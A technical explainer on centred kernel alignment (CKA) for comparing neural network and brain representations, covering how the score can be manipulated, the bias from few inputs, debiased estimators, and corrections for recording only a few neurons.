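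### Lowering the score without losing information

Multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix can also change CKA without any training, and the network's output stays exactly the same if the next layer's weights undo the multiplication. Davari and colleagues multiplied their artificial data from two 1,000-dimensional cubes by random invertible matrices whose entries had mean μ and standard deviation σ. CKA between the original and transformed data fell to around 0 even when μ and σ were both small.

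In the feature-space formula, CKA drops because a nonzero mean makes the matrix stretch one direction far more than the others, and that direction dominates the score. CKA is about 0.06 when μ and σ are equal but about 0.7 when μ is zero, so most of the drop comes from that one direction.

Strong, irrelevant noise also lowers CKA. William Qian and Cengiz Pehlevan derived their bound on this effect in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* while looking for networks that solve a familiar task in a new way. They added a training penalty for resembling a network that had already learned the task. CKA would have made a poor penalty because a network could lower it by keeping the old solution intact in a few dimensions and filling the rest with activity unrelated to the task.

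To see how low the score can go, let K be the original's centred Gram matrix. If the noise has many more features than there are inputs, the noise vectors of any two inputs are almost perpendicular and have almost the same length. The noise therefore adds roughly the same amount, s, to every diagonal entry of the Gram matrix and almost nothing elsewhere. The noisy copy has the Gram matrix K + sI, and as s grows,

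CKA → tr(K) / ( ‖K‖ · √n ) = √(PR/n)

where PR is the participation ratio of the original. It cannot exceed k, the number of dimensions that the original occupies, so the limit is at most √(k/n). This is Qian and Pehlevan's bound.

The noise has to be very strong to get near this limit. Suppose the original has ten equal components and there are 1,000 inputs.

| Total variance of the noise, relative to the original | CKA with the original |
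|---|---|
| Equal | 0.995 |
| 10 times | 0.74 |
| 100 times | 0.20 |
| Limit | 0.10 |

Qian and Pehlevan derived the bound for very strong noise and did not train a network to exploit it. They instead penalised how well a linear regression could predict the old network's activity from the new one's. Noise in separate dimensions cannot lower that score, because the regression can give those dimensions zero weight. Predicting the new network's activity from the old one's would have had the same weakness as CKA, because the old network's activity cannot be used to predict the noise.

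### CKA as a training objective

Some researchers raise CKA deliberately because they want a model to resemble something else. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image classifiers to match recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of six macaques. This region is a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. The alignment loss was based on CKA, and the training also preserved object-recognition accuracy.

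A higher CKA on the training recordings would show only that the optimisation had worked. Cloos and colleagues found that even random numbers can be optimised to score highly against brain recordings. Dapello and colleagues therefore tested the models on recordings from animals they had left out of training. Models that were more similar to IT in these animals also agreed more closely with human behaviour and were more robust to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors.

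These improvements carried over to images with different statistics, but not to object categories missing from the IT training set. The models apparently hadn't learned a general way of representing objects as IT does. Dapello and colleagues call for larger neural datasets to extend the gains.

The improvements may not have come from the content of the recordings, because an extra training target can also help by acting as a regulariser, a constraint that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. The usual control is to train on shuffled recordings, so that each image is paired with the brain's response to a different image. In earlier studies that aligned networks with the primary visual cortex (V1), noise with similar statistics gave comparable gains.

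Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, ran the shuffling control for three alignment losses, using recordings from V1, V4 (an intermediate area) and IT together. The outcome depended on the loss:

- With VICReg, which pulls paired representations together while keeping their features varied, robustness was significantly better with the real pairing for 9 of 19 types of image corruption.
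- With InfoNCE, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart, shuffling made no difference.
- With a deep version of CCA, shuffling sharply reduced robustness to every corruption, but the correctly paired recordings had brought no significant improvement over a network without brain data.

The CCA result shows that the control also needs an ordinary network for comparison, because a gap between real and shuffled recordings can arise from shuffled targets making a network worse, even if real ones don't improve it. Jain and colleagues did not test CKA, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement in Dapello and colleagues' study came from the neural content.

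Other evidence suggests that the content of the neural data can affect robustness. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, examined networks aligned with seven areas of the human visual cortex. Alignment with later areas made networks more robust, and the aligned networks consistently outperformed controls trained with random signals or shuffled responses.

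Shao and colleagues then looked for an explanation and found that networks relying more on a middle band of spatial frequencies, the level of detail people use to recognise objects, were almost always more robust (rank correlation 0.98). But when they trained networks directly to rely on that band, robustness did not improve and sometimes got worse. CKA could likewise rise with robustness without causing it.

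Robustness by itself also does not indicate a brain-like representation. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares nine networks trained to resist adversarial attacks with macaque V4 and IT. These networks were no more similar to the brain than ordinary networks on a measure based on trial-by-trial decisions.

CKA is weak evidence of similarity once a network has been trained to optimise it, so any claim of similarity needs support from tests that the training did not optimise. This also applies to knowledge distillation with 1 − CKA as the loss. A student can greatly reduce that loss by matching the teacher's largest components, without learning the small ones that a task may need.

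### What the manipulations prove

Davari and colleagues produced networks with nearly the same accuracy but very different CKA maps, which shows that accuracy does not determine the map. Their optimisation followed the gradient of the CKA scores, which most training does not do, so the result does not show that ordinary training produces such networks.

They go too far in describing a high CKA between the first and last layers of an accurate network as "contradictory to the previous findings". Kornblith and colleagues reported how layers compare in networks with ordinary training, and a network trained specifically to break that pattern doesn't contradict their findings. It does refute the stronger claim that an accurate network must have dissimilar early and late layers.

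Among ordinary models, higher CKA goes with more similar behaviour to some extent, as Bo and colleagues found for vision models. This relationship would be very unlikely if ordinary training produced CKA maps as arbitrary as the drawings, but it is an average over many pairs of models, so individual pairs can be exceptions.

There is also evidence that ordinary training can produce similar problems. The outlying images in wide classifiers and the displaced first tokens in language models both arise without any CKA term in the loss. Davari and colleagues also compared three networks: one trained on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, one trained to memorise random labels, and one left untrained. CKA between their early layers was relatively high, but the filters in those layers looked very different, and probes showed that the features were not equally useful for classifying images.

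A defender of CKA could also object that the manipulated networks really are different inside, and that the score should reflect this even if accuracy does not. Qian and Pehlevan's recurrent networks, for example, had similar accuracy on familiar inputs but worked differently. In a task that required adding up one of two input streams, the standard networks held the running total in nearly stable states, whereas the penalised networks used oscillations. The penalised networks usually did somewhat worse under training conditions, but in a memory task, one of them clearly outperformed the standard networks when noise was high and the delay was long.

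This objection is convincing when a network computes in a new way, but less so when the change displaces a group of points that the output layer ignores, or applies a matrix that the next layer cancels. CKA registers all three as changes in geometry, and we cannot tell them apart from the score alone.

Davari and colleagues advise caution about pretrained models of unknown origin, and these manipulations show why. Someone who downloads a network's weights can't rule out a hidden CKA term in the training loss, as a researcher who trained it from a known recipe could. The ResNet-34 manipulation took only 15 extra passes through the training data. Its effect persisted on lymph-node scans, so testing on different images may not reveal it.

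These experiments altered scores between layers of the same network, so they do not show how easily a developer could disguise one model's resemblance to another. The results with the invertible matrix and the added noise suggest that lowering the score between two models would be easy. Plotting the first two principal components is an easy way to check for displaced points, and it revealed them in the network that Davari and colleagues examined.

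## Why unrelated data score high when samples are few

Two representations with nothing in common can get a high CKA score when there are few inputs and many features. With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 random features in each representation, the standard formula, known as biased CKA, gives about 0.91. A debiased version removes most of the error, but published studies use both, often under the same name.

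### Self-similarity on the diagonal

Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is an input's similarity with itself, which is the squared length of its row in the representation matrix. These entries are positive, and with many features they are much larger than the off-diagonal entries. Both Gram matrices therefore have large values in the same n positions, whatever the data. HSIC multiplies matching entries and adds the products, so the two diagonals raise the score even if the systems arrange the inputs in unrelated ways.

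To see how large this effect is, suppose X has d₁ features and every entry is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. A diagonal entry of XXᵀ is a sum of d₁ squares that average 1, so it is about d₁. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of d₁ products that average 0, so it also averages 0, with a typical size of √d₁. With 10,000 features, an input's similarity to itself is about 10,000, and its similarity to any other input is typically about 100, positive or negative.

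The n diagonal entries add about nd₁² to the sum of squares, and the roughly n² others add about n²d₁. The same holds for Y with d₂ features. In the numerator of CKA, the off-diagonal products cancel on average, which leaves the diagonal's contribution of nd₁d₂. For large n, centring hardly changes these sums, so

CKA ≈ nd₁d₂ / √( (nd₁² + n²d₁)(nd₂² + n²d₂) ) = 1 / √( (1 + n/d₁)(1 + n/d₂) )

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives this null baseline for large n, d₁ and d₂. In 2008, Age Smilde and colleagues published nearly the same approximation for the RV coefficient, with n + 1 in place of n. If both representations have d features, the baseline simplifies to d/(n + d).

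| Inputs (n) | Features on each side (d) | Biased CKA of independent random data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 768 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 768 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 768 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.91 |

A layer of BERT base has 768 units, so the first three rows show how the baseline falls as a study of that model uses more inputs. The study would need about 76,000 inputs to bring the baseline down to 0.01.

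The effect doesn't depend on the random numbers being Gaussian. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, simulated unrelated data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 features, using both Gaussian and heavier-tailed distributions. Uncorrected CKA rose with the ratio of features to inputs (d/n) in every case.

RBF CKA has the same problem, because the Gaussian similarity of an input with itself is always 1. At a very narrow bandwidth, both Gram matrices are nearly the identity matrix, so biased CKA is close to 1 for any two datasets. This happens in Davari and colleagues' test on cubes of random points.

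### A brain region's size can set its score

Brain studies are especially prone to this error because scanner time limits the number of images, while a single network layer can have tens of thousands of units. Suppose people view 720 images, and we compare their brain responses with a layer of 25,088 units (512 channels on a 7-by-7 grid, as in the last convolutional stage of the image classifier ResNet18).

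The sizes of the brain regions below come from Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. In their data, the primary visual cortex (V1) averaged 997 voxels per person. Random data of that size have a baseline of

1 / √( (1 + 720/997)(1 + 720/25,088) ) = 0.75

The left fusiform face area (FFA), a small region that responds strongly to faces, averaged 112 voxels, which gives a baseline of 0.36. V1 would appear to match the layer twice as well as left FFA, even if neither region's responses contained any signal. The baseline for the same region can also differ between people. Left FFA had 60 voxels in one participant, for a baseline of 0.27, and 154 in another, for a baseline of 0.41.

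### Correlated features lower the baseline

These figures assume that features vary independently, but the responses of real units and voxels are correlated. A more general baseline comes from shuffling the rows of Y, so that each input in X is paired with a random input in Y. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that the average biased CKA over all possible shuffles is exactly

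√( PR_X · PR_Y ) / (n − 1)

where PR_X and PR_Y are the participation ratios of the two representations on these n inputs. Shi and colleagues note that statisticians already had this result for the RV coefficient.

The proof averages one centred Gram matrix, L, over every ordering of the inputs while the other, K, stays fixed. In the resulting average, all diagonal entries are equal, and so are all off-diagonal entries. Its rows still sum to zero, so it depends only on the trace of L. The average numerator of CKA is therefore tr(K)·tr(L)/(n − 1). Dividing by the Frobenius norms of K and L expresses the result in terms of their participation ratios.

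The formula matches a direct count in the four-input example. The features x = (1, 1, −1, −1) and y = (1, −1, 1, −1) each have a participation ratio of 1, so the formula gives a baseline of 1/3. The two positive values of y can be placed among the four inputs in six ways. Two of these placements reproduce the grouping in x and score 1, and the other four score 0, so the average is also 1/3.

For independent random features, the participation ratio on n inputs is about nd/(n + d), which gives the earlier formula. Correlations between features reduce this ratio, often by a lot. If the V1 responses had a participation ratio of 20 and the network layer one of 30, the baseline with 720 images would be √600/719 = 0.03, compared with 0.75 for independent features. The figures for random data therefore overstate the baseline for most real recordings. Researchers can calculate the correct baseline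 from the Gram matrices they already have, without shuffling.

### The debiased estimator

The correction is older than the use of CKA on neural networks. Le Song and colleagues derived an unbiased estimator of HSIC in 2007, and Gábor Székely and Maria Rizzo published a numerically more stable form in 2014. Kornblith and colleagues used that form to compute a debiased CKA in an updated version of their 2019 paper.

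The calculation starts from the uncentred Gram matrices and sets their diagonals to zero. It then centres each off-diagonal entry with slightly different divisors from the usual ones:

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2))

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the sums of rows i and j after the diagonal has gone, and t is the sum of the whole matrix. The diagonal of K̃ stays at zero. The same steps turn L into L̃, and the unbiased HSIC is

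HSIC(K, L) = Σᵢ≠ⱼ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ / (n(n − 3))

Debiased CKA divides this by √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)), using the same estimator throughout. It needs at least four inputs.

Chun and colleagues explain why this works. HSIC is meant to be an average over pairs of inputs drawn independently of each other. The standard formula averages over all n² combinations of rows and columns, including the n combinations that pair an input with itself, which the unbiased estimator leaves out. These self-pairs make up 1/n of the total, so the bias in HSIC shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

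The diagonal must be removed before centring, because ordinary centring subtracts row means that include the self-similarities, which would spread part of the diagonal over the other entries. The divisors n − 2 and n − 1 make each row sum to zero without the diagonal.

Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1. In the four-input example, x and y score −0.5, while x scores 1 with itself. Of the six placements of y, two score 1 and four score −0.5, so the average is 0. A negative score therefore means only that the agreement is lower than the average for random pairings. Replacing negative scores with 0 would bring back an upward bias.

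Shi and colleagues also prove that, after shuffling, the average squared debiased score for n inputs is 2/(n(n − 3)), whatever the data. This is one divided by the number of values that can vary freely in a symmetric n × n table with a zero diagonal and rows that sum to zero. For 720 inputs, the typical chance score is about 0.002, so a debiased CKA of 0.02 is small but far above chance. For four inputs, the typical chance score is about 0.71, which makes debiased CKA almost useless.

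When all inputs lie about equally far from the mean, a simple approximation relates the two versions:

biased CKA ≈ √(PR_X · PR_Y)/n + √( (1 − PR_X/n)(1 − PR_Y/n) ) × debiased CKA

If both participation ratios are half of n, as they are for random data with n = d, debiased scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 correspond to biased scores of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The bias compresses the scale into its upper half, so it can make a weak match look strong but hardly affects a near-perfect one.

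A small bias remains after the correction because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not necessarily unbiased. Chun and colleagues found this bias to be minor in their tests, and averaging each HSIC value over repeated samples before dividing reduces it further. The correction also accounts only for the number of inputs, so recording too few neurons still lowers the score of matching representations.

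### Working in batches

A Gram matrix for 100,000 inputs has 10 billion entries, so researchers often split the inputs into batches. Unbiased HSIC works well for this because its expected value is the same for small and large batches. The usual procedure averages each of CKA's three HSIC terms over all the batches before computing the ratio.

Averaging the biased CKA of each batch would not remove the bias. With 256 inputs per batch and 768 independent features on each side, unrelated data score about 0.75 in every batch, so the average is also about 0.75, however many batches there are. *MiniWAM* (2026), which uses CKA to compare the backbones of models that predict and act, therefore rules out averaging scores already normalised within each batch.

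*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) describes another option, which is to load 25,000 inputs in blocks but join them into a full Gram matrix before estimating HSIC. The layers have 1,024 or 2,048 units, far fewer than the number of inputs, but independent features of those sizes would still have a biased CKA of about 0.05. Debiased CKA was at most 0.00054 for shuffled pairs.

### Tests on brain recordings

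Murphy and colleagues tested biased and debiased CKA on random numbers and then on recordings. In the first test, they compared a fixed matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 random features with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 features. Biased CKA rose steadily with the number of features, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. RV2 also stayed near zero. It is a modified RV coefficient that also removes the diagonal but works only with dot products.

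By the baseline formula, the biased score should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 in this test. It can't go higher because the fixed square matrix contributes a factor of 1/√2. Murphy and colleagues state that random data can push biased CKA to its maximum of 1, but this happens only when both matrices have far more features than inputs.

The recordings came from THINGS, a public collection of brain responses to photographs of objects. Three people had viewed images from 720 classes during functional MRI (fMRI), which measures activity through changes in blood oxygen. Four had viewed images from 1,854 classes during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field. Murphy and colleagues used one image per class, with data from all three fMRI participants and three of the MEG participants. They kept the MEG data from the 39 sensors at the back of the head, near the visual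 cortex.

They compared these responses with the layers of two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, whose stages imitate those of the visual cortex. Each comparison had two controls. The random control replaced the recording with a random matrix of the same size. The shuffled control kept the recording but shuffled its rows, so that the network's response to one image was paired with the brain's response to another.

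| Data compared with the networks | Biased CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | High | About 0 |
| fMRI from V1, shuffled | Well above 0 | About 0 |
| fMRI from V1, correct order | Slightly higher than shuffled | Small but positive |
| MEG, shuffled | Well above 0 | About 0 |
| MEG, correct order | Same as shuffled | About 0 |

Biased CKA with V1 rose from layer to layer in both networks, but it rose in the same way when the recordings were shuffled, so the rise does not show that V1 is most like their late layers. After shuffling, the average score depends only on n and the two participation ratios. The V1 recordings were the same for every layer, so the rise must come from higher participation ratios in the later layers.

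Murphy and colleagues then repeated the comparison for nine brain regions. With debiased CKA, early visual regions were most similar to early network layers, and later regions to later layers. Biased CKA did not recover this pattern, which neuroscientists had been reporting since 2014. In every region and layer, the biased score for correctly ordered data was only slightly above the score for shuffled data.

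They also shuffled an increasing share of the images, from none to all. The scores between V1 and the first three ResNet18 layers they tested fell gradually. Shuffling made no difference for the left parahippocampal place area, a region that responds to scenes, where debiased CKA had already shown no match.

The debiased scores were small even where they were clearly positive. Noise in the responses and the limited number of voxels are plausible causes, because both reduce the score. Murphy and colleagues suspect the limited number of images, but that seems unlikely to be the main reason. Having few images makes debiased scores more variable but should hardly lower their average.

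### What the two controls measure

Shuffled recordings and random numbers of the same size had different biased CKA scores, so Murphy and colleagues suggested that biased CKA responds to a general pattern in brain data, such as what fMRI responses typically look like. They also tried random numbers with the same mean and standard deviation as each voxel, and these scored no differently from ordinary random numbers.

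The formula from Shi and colleagues gives a simpler explanation of the shuffled scores, one that doesn't require CKA to be sensitive to anything specific to brain data. Neighbouring voxels respond alike, so recordings have a lower participation ratio than independent random numbers, and therefore a lower baseline. Matching the means changes nothing because centring removes them, and matching the standard deviations doesn't reproduce the correlations between voxels.

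For the same reason, the shuffled control gives a better null baseline than the random one. It keeps every correlation within the recording and destroys only the link between the two systems. The random control shows that matrix size alone can produce a high score, but it exaggerates how much of a result is due to chance. Gröger and colleagues turned shuffling into a general method for calibrating similarity measures. For CKA, its results closely match those of the debiased formula.

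Murphy and colleagues also compared a fixed network layer with longer and longer stretches of the MEG recording. Each time point adds 39 features, so a full second, at 200 time points per second, has 7,800. With 1,854 images and a layer of 25,088 units, the baseline for independent random data rises from 0.14 for one time point to 0.87 for a full second. A plot of biased CKA could therefore suggest that the match builds up over time when only the number of features has grown.

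The debiased score of about 0 for MEG doesn't show that the networks and the visual cortex have nothing in common. Murphy and colleagues used only one way of cleaning the signal, and they expect that more data or better processing would make a match easier to detect.

### Noise can raise biased CKA

In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) found that adding noise to a representation can increase its biased CKA with another. They asked the language model Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions, and recorded its hidden states while it wrote. They compared these states with the vision model DINOv2's representations of the images. Averaging the hidden states over all 128 generated tokens gave a debiased CKA of 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the best single token.

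Averaging also reduces noise, which might have raised the score for reasons unrelated to the images. To test this, Wang and colleagues ran 100 trials in which they added random noise, equally strong in every direction, to the averaged states. Adding noise lowered debiased CKA when captions and images were correctly paired. When the pairs were shuffled, the noisy scores scattered around the original score. Biased CKA increased with noise, even though the noise contained no information about the images.

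As noise comes to dominate the diagonal of one representation's Gram matrix, that representation's biased CKA with any other approaches √(PR/n), where PR is the other representation's participation ratio. Noise therefore moves the CKA of unrelated pairs up towards this value and that of matching pairs down towards it. This explains the earlier result, from *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, that strong noise lowers the CKA between a representation and its copy.

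The table shows this for 1,000 inputs and representations with ten equal components, when one side of each pair receives the noise.

| Variance of the noise, relative to the original | Biased CKA, matching pair | Biased CKA, unrelated pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01 |
| Equal | 0.995 | 0.02 |
| 10 times | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 100 times | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Limit | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Debiased CKA ignores the diagonal, so if the noise has enough features, the score stays near 1 for the matching pair and near 0 for the unrelated one. With fewer features, the noise also changes the similarities between different inputs, which lowers the debiased score of a matching pair. This probably explains why noise lowered the score for Wang and colleagues' correctly paired data.

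### Which version studies use

Several recent papers use debiased CKA. Wang and colleagues use it as their main measure. *MIRCID* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it with both linear and Gaussian similarities to compare gene activity with predicted levels of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes. *MiniWAM* reports debiased CKA, keeps the conventional score as a check, and adds a control with random pairs. A trained model's score is evidence of learned similarity only if it is higher than the control's.

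These examples don't show how common the debiased version is. Chun and colleagues call it the current version in both deep learning and neuroscience, but Murphy and colleagues found that biased CKA still appeared in publications five years after the 2019 paper. They also note that studies that used CKA to compare networks with brains or to make networks more brain-like, including the work of Dapello and colleagues on macaques, did not specify the debiased version.

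The name "CKA" does not specify which estimator of HSIC a study used. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) lists three that researchers use in CKA: the standard one, the unbiased one, and a third whose bias shrinks with n² instead of n. Knowing that a study used Kornblith and colleagues' code does not identify the estimator either, because Murphy and colleagues calculated both the standard and unbiased versions with it.

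Debiased CKA is sometimes a better training objective than biased CKA, but not always. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) describes an attempt to train blocks of GPT-2 Small to resemble blocks of GPT-2 Large by raising their CKA. The biased score was already 0.98 before any training, which left little room for improvement. The Gram matrices, computed on batches of 256 examples, contained a few very large values, which the researchers traced to self-similarity. Some of the 0.98 may have reflected real similarity, because an untrained network still receives the same text and preserves some of its structure. The researchers switched to debiased CKA for this pair of models, but in other experiments it gave similar or worse results.

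If a paper doesn't specify the version, readers can calculate the baseline for independent features from the numbers of inputs and features. A biased score far above that baseline usually indicates some real correspondence. A score near or below it could still be meaningful if the features are strongly correlated, but readers need the participation ratios or a shuffled control to tell.

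## Why matching populations score low when few neurons are recorded

Debiased CKA removes the error from testing only some of the possible inputs. But in brain recordings, electrodes pick up activity from only a few hundred sites in an area with millions of neurons. The columns of the representation matrix are therefore a sample too, which lowers the score. Two populations that arrange every stimulus identically have a true CKA of 1, but recording 50 neurons from each can give a debiased CKA of about 0.34.

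### Neurons paired with themselves

In the feature-space formula, the numerator of CKA sums the squared covariances between neurons in X and neurons in Y. The denominator does the same within each system, so it also pairs every neuron with itself. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which is usually much larger than its covariance with another neuron. These self-pairs make up a negligible share of the total in a complete population, but with 50 neurons they are 50 of the 2,500 pairs, and they make the denominator too large. The numerator has no self-pairs because the two systems have different neurons, so the score is too low.

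Chun and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the loss. Suppose that every neuron has a variance of 1, and let g be the participation ratio of the full population. In a large population, the average squared covariance between two different neurons is then about 1/g. A sample of d neurons has d self-pairs that contribute 1 each and d(d − 1) other pairs that contribute 1/g each on average, so the mean over all d² pairs is

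1/d + (1 − 1/d)/g = (1/g) × (1 + (g − 1)/d)

The full population would give 1/g, so sampling inflates this part of the denominator by a factor of 1 + (g − 1)/d. Combining the two systems gives

debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √( (1 + (g₁ − 1)/d₁)(1 + (g₂ − 1)/d₂) )

The table shows the resulting score when we record the same number of neurons from each of two perfectly aligned populations with the same g.

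| Neurons recorded from each | g = 10 | g = 100 | g = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

A network layer itself needs no correction, because all its units are available. Fifty neurons from a population with g = 100 would therefore score 0.58 against a perfectly matching layer.

Recording only some of the neurons can reverse the ranking of two brain areas. Suppose we record 60 neurons from each area and compare both with the same layer. The first area has a g of 20 and a true CKA of 0.4, and the second has a g of 200 and a true CKA of 0.6. The debiased scores are 0.35 and 0.29, so the area that matches less well gets the higher score. Ranking several complete layers against one recording is safer, because sampling shrinks all their scores by the same factor.

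The formula assumes that the recorded neurons are drawn at random from the population and all have the same variance. Unequal variances lower the score further. If half of the neurons never respond, 50 recorded neurons include only about 25 that do, and the score for g = 100 falls from 0.34 to 0.20. Electrodes on one array also sit close together, so the result may apply only to the part of the brain area they reached.

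### Leaving out the self-pairs

Chun and colleagues propose an estimator that averages only over pairs of different inputs and different neurons. If the two systems have no neurons in common, this changes only the denominator of debiased CKA. The estimator has to be computed from individual neurons' responses rather than from Gram matrices, because each entry of a Gram matrix already sums over neurons. It applies to linear CKA but not to CKA with a Gaussian kernel, because a Gaussian similarity isn't a sum over neurons and so has no separate self-pairs to remove.

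In a simulation, 200 neurons were sampled from each of two identical populations, with g = 300. For these values, the formula predicts a debiased CKA of 0.40, although the true value is 1. The corrected estimate was close to 1.

The corrected score, like debiased CKA, still has a small bias because it is a ratio. This bias shrinks with more inputs and neurons. In the tests, averaging HSIC values before dividing made little difference except with very few neurons. The corrected score is also no longer a cosine, so a single estimate can exceed 1.

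It may seem simpler to calculate the shrinkage factor and divide by it, but that requires the g of the full population, and the participation ratio of a small recording is too low. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025), the same four researchers show that the measured value ĝ roughly follows

1/ĝ ≈ 1/n + 1/d + 1/g

With 1,000 inputs, 50 neurons and a true g of 100, the measured participation ratio is about 32. Using 32 makes the shrinkage factor 0.62 instead of 0.34, so the "corrected" score of two identical populations would be 0.55. Their own estimate of g again leaves out repeated inputs and neurons. In recordings from mouse V1, macaque V4 and IT (the inferior temporal cortex), and human IT, this estimate hardly changed with the number of images or recording sites.

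Chun and colleagues tested the corrected CKA on recordings from two macaques that had viewed about 20,000 photographs of objects. One animal had 1,046 electrodes and the other 960, spread over V1, V4 and IT. Each column of the matrix held the activity recorded by one electrode, which picks up several nearby neurons.

The first test compared two separate sets of electrodes drawn at random from one area of one animal. Both sets sample the same population, so the true CKA is 1. With 2,000 images, biased and debiased CKA were nearly the same. Both were far too low and depended strongly on the number of electrodes, while the corrected estimate stayed close to 1 even with very few electrodes.

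A score that is too low is especially misleading when researchers treat dissimilarity as the finding. Chun and colleagues also compared how one brain area responds to two categories of object, where a low CKA would suggest that the area separates the categories. For this comparison, the matrices are transposed, with the shared electrodes as rows and the images as columns, so the images become the sampled features. Debiased CKA suggested that V1 already separates categories, but the corrected score was near 1 for every pair, which fits V1's role as an area that responds to simple visual features. In IT, pairs of natural objects were more distinct, but pairs of artificial objects still scored near 1.

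### The disagreement about random data

Murphy and colleagues recommended debiased CKA for comparing representations of different sizes because it stayed near zero for random data regardless of the number of features. Chun and colleagues agree with the observation but not the recommendation. Random data can't reveal the problem because the number of neurons changes the score by multiplying it, and zero times any factor is still zero.

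They also point out that biased CKA between random matrices falls to zero as the number of inputs grows, even when the number of neurons is fixed. The high score for random data is therefore an error caused by sampling a finite number of inputs, and a debiased score of zero shows only that this error has been removed.

In Murphy and colleagues' study, V1 had 997 voxels and the left fusiform face area had 112. If these were random samples from populations with a g of 100, and both regions matched a network layer equally well, V1 would still score 31% higher.

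This objection is weaker for fMRI than for electrodes. A scan covers the whole region, and each voxel averages over many neurons, so a claim about the pattern of voxels may not involve any sampling of features. Murphy and colleagues' finding that the order of visual regions matches the order of network layers is also fairly safe, because it compares layers within each region, where the shrinkage is the same for all of them. Chun and colleagues found the same pattern with biased, debiased and corrected CKA. Comparing the size of scores between regions or participants is riskier, because the numbers of voxels differ.

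### How few neurons distort the components

*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) explains the low scores in terms of principal components. When few neurons are recorded, the pattern measured for each component mixes with the patterns of other components. The largest components remain recognisable with the fewest neurons. In a simple case with one large component and many equal small ones, the large component's measured pattern has almost no overlap with the true one if the component's variance is below a sharp threshold, which depends on n/d.

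This explanation is compatible with the one based on self-pairs. Sampling distorts both the variances and the patterns, but Kang and colleagues note that the two changes offset each other in the numerator of CKA. The drop in CKA therefore comes from the denominator.

Measures that do not weight components by variance lack this protection. Kang and colleagues simulated a brain and two models, where the first model shared the brain's three largest components and the second shared the next three. The second model had the higher true similarity under SVCCA with ten components. With 30 neurons and 200 stimuli, its SVCCA score was lower than the first model's, because its shared components were smaller and sampling distorted them more. With CKA, two complete models compared with the same recording should keep their order on average, although chance can reverse it in a particular sample.

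Kang and colleagues also propose a correction. They assume that the variances of the full population follow a power law and estimate its slope from the recording. They use the slope to calculate how much each measured pattern should overlap with the true patterns, then search for the true overlaps between brain and model that best explain the measured overlaps. The method recovers only the largest components, but these largely determine CKA.

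For simulated populations with a true CKA of 1, the method gave a value close to 1 from about 20 neurons. With 20 of the 103 neurons in a recording from macaque V2, it raised the scores of all the models tested. The true values for V2 are unknown, so this result doesn't show that the correction was the right size. Chun and colleagues' estimator makes no assumption about the variances, so it is the safer choice if only the overall score matters.

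Bertram and colleagues report that in mouse retina and V1, about 5% of the neurons, even chosen at random, had a CKA close to the maximum with the full population. This seems to contradict all of the above, but it is consistent with the shrinkage formula if the responses have few dimensions. With a g of 5, a random 50 out of 1,000 neurons would score 0.96 against the whole set, but with a g of 100 they would score 0.61. The participation ratio also depends on the stimuli and can't exceed n − 1, so a sample of neurons that is large enough for a few simple stimuli may be too small for thousands of photographs.

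### Similarity between animals as a reference level

Even without sampling error, we shouldn't expect a good model of a brain area to score 1, because animals differ from one another. Chun and colleagues compared the same area in the two monkeys and found a corrected CKA of about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. A model that perfectly reproduced one monkey's IT responses would therefore score only about 0.3 against the other monkey.

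A model's score in a brain area should therefore be compared with the similarity between monkeys in that area, which serves as a reference level. For example, a corrected score of 0.27 would be 90% of the reference level in IT but only 45% in V1. Chun and colleagues compared the three areas with two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, using 1,000 images. Relative to the reference level, the networks came about equally close in all three areas. Their best score was generally higher for V1 than for IT, but similarity between the monkeys was also higher in V1, by a similar factor, so the higher score doesn't show that the networks model early vision better.

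This comparison needs corrected scores. For V1, the three versions of CKA gave similar scores, but for V4 and IT the biased and debiased scores were much lower than the corrected ones. These lower scores had not leveled off as Chun and colleagues added electrodes, even when they used every electrode. Dividing a debiased model score by a corrected score between animals would make the model look worse than it is.

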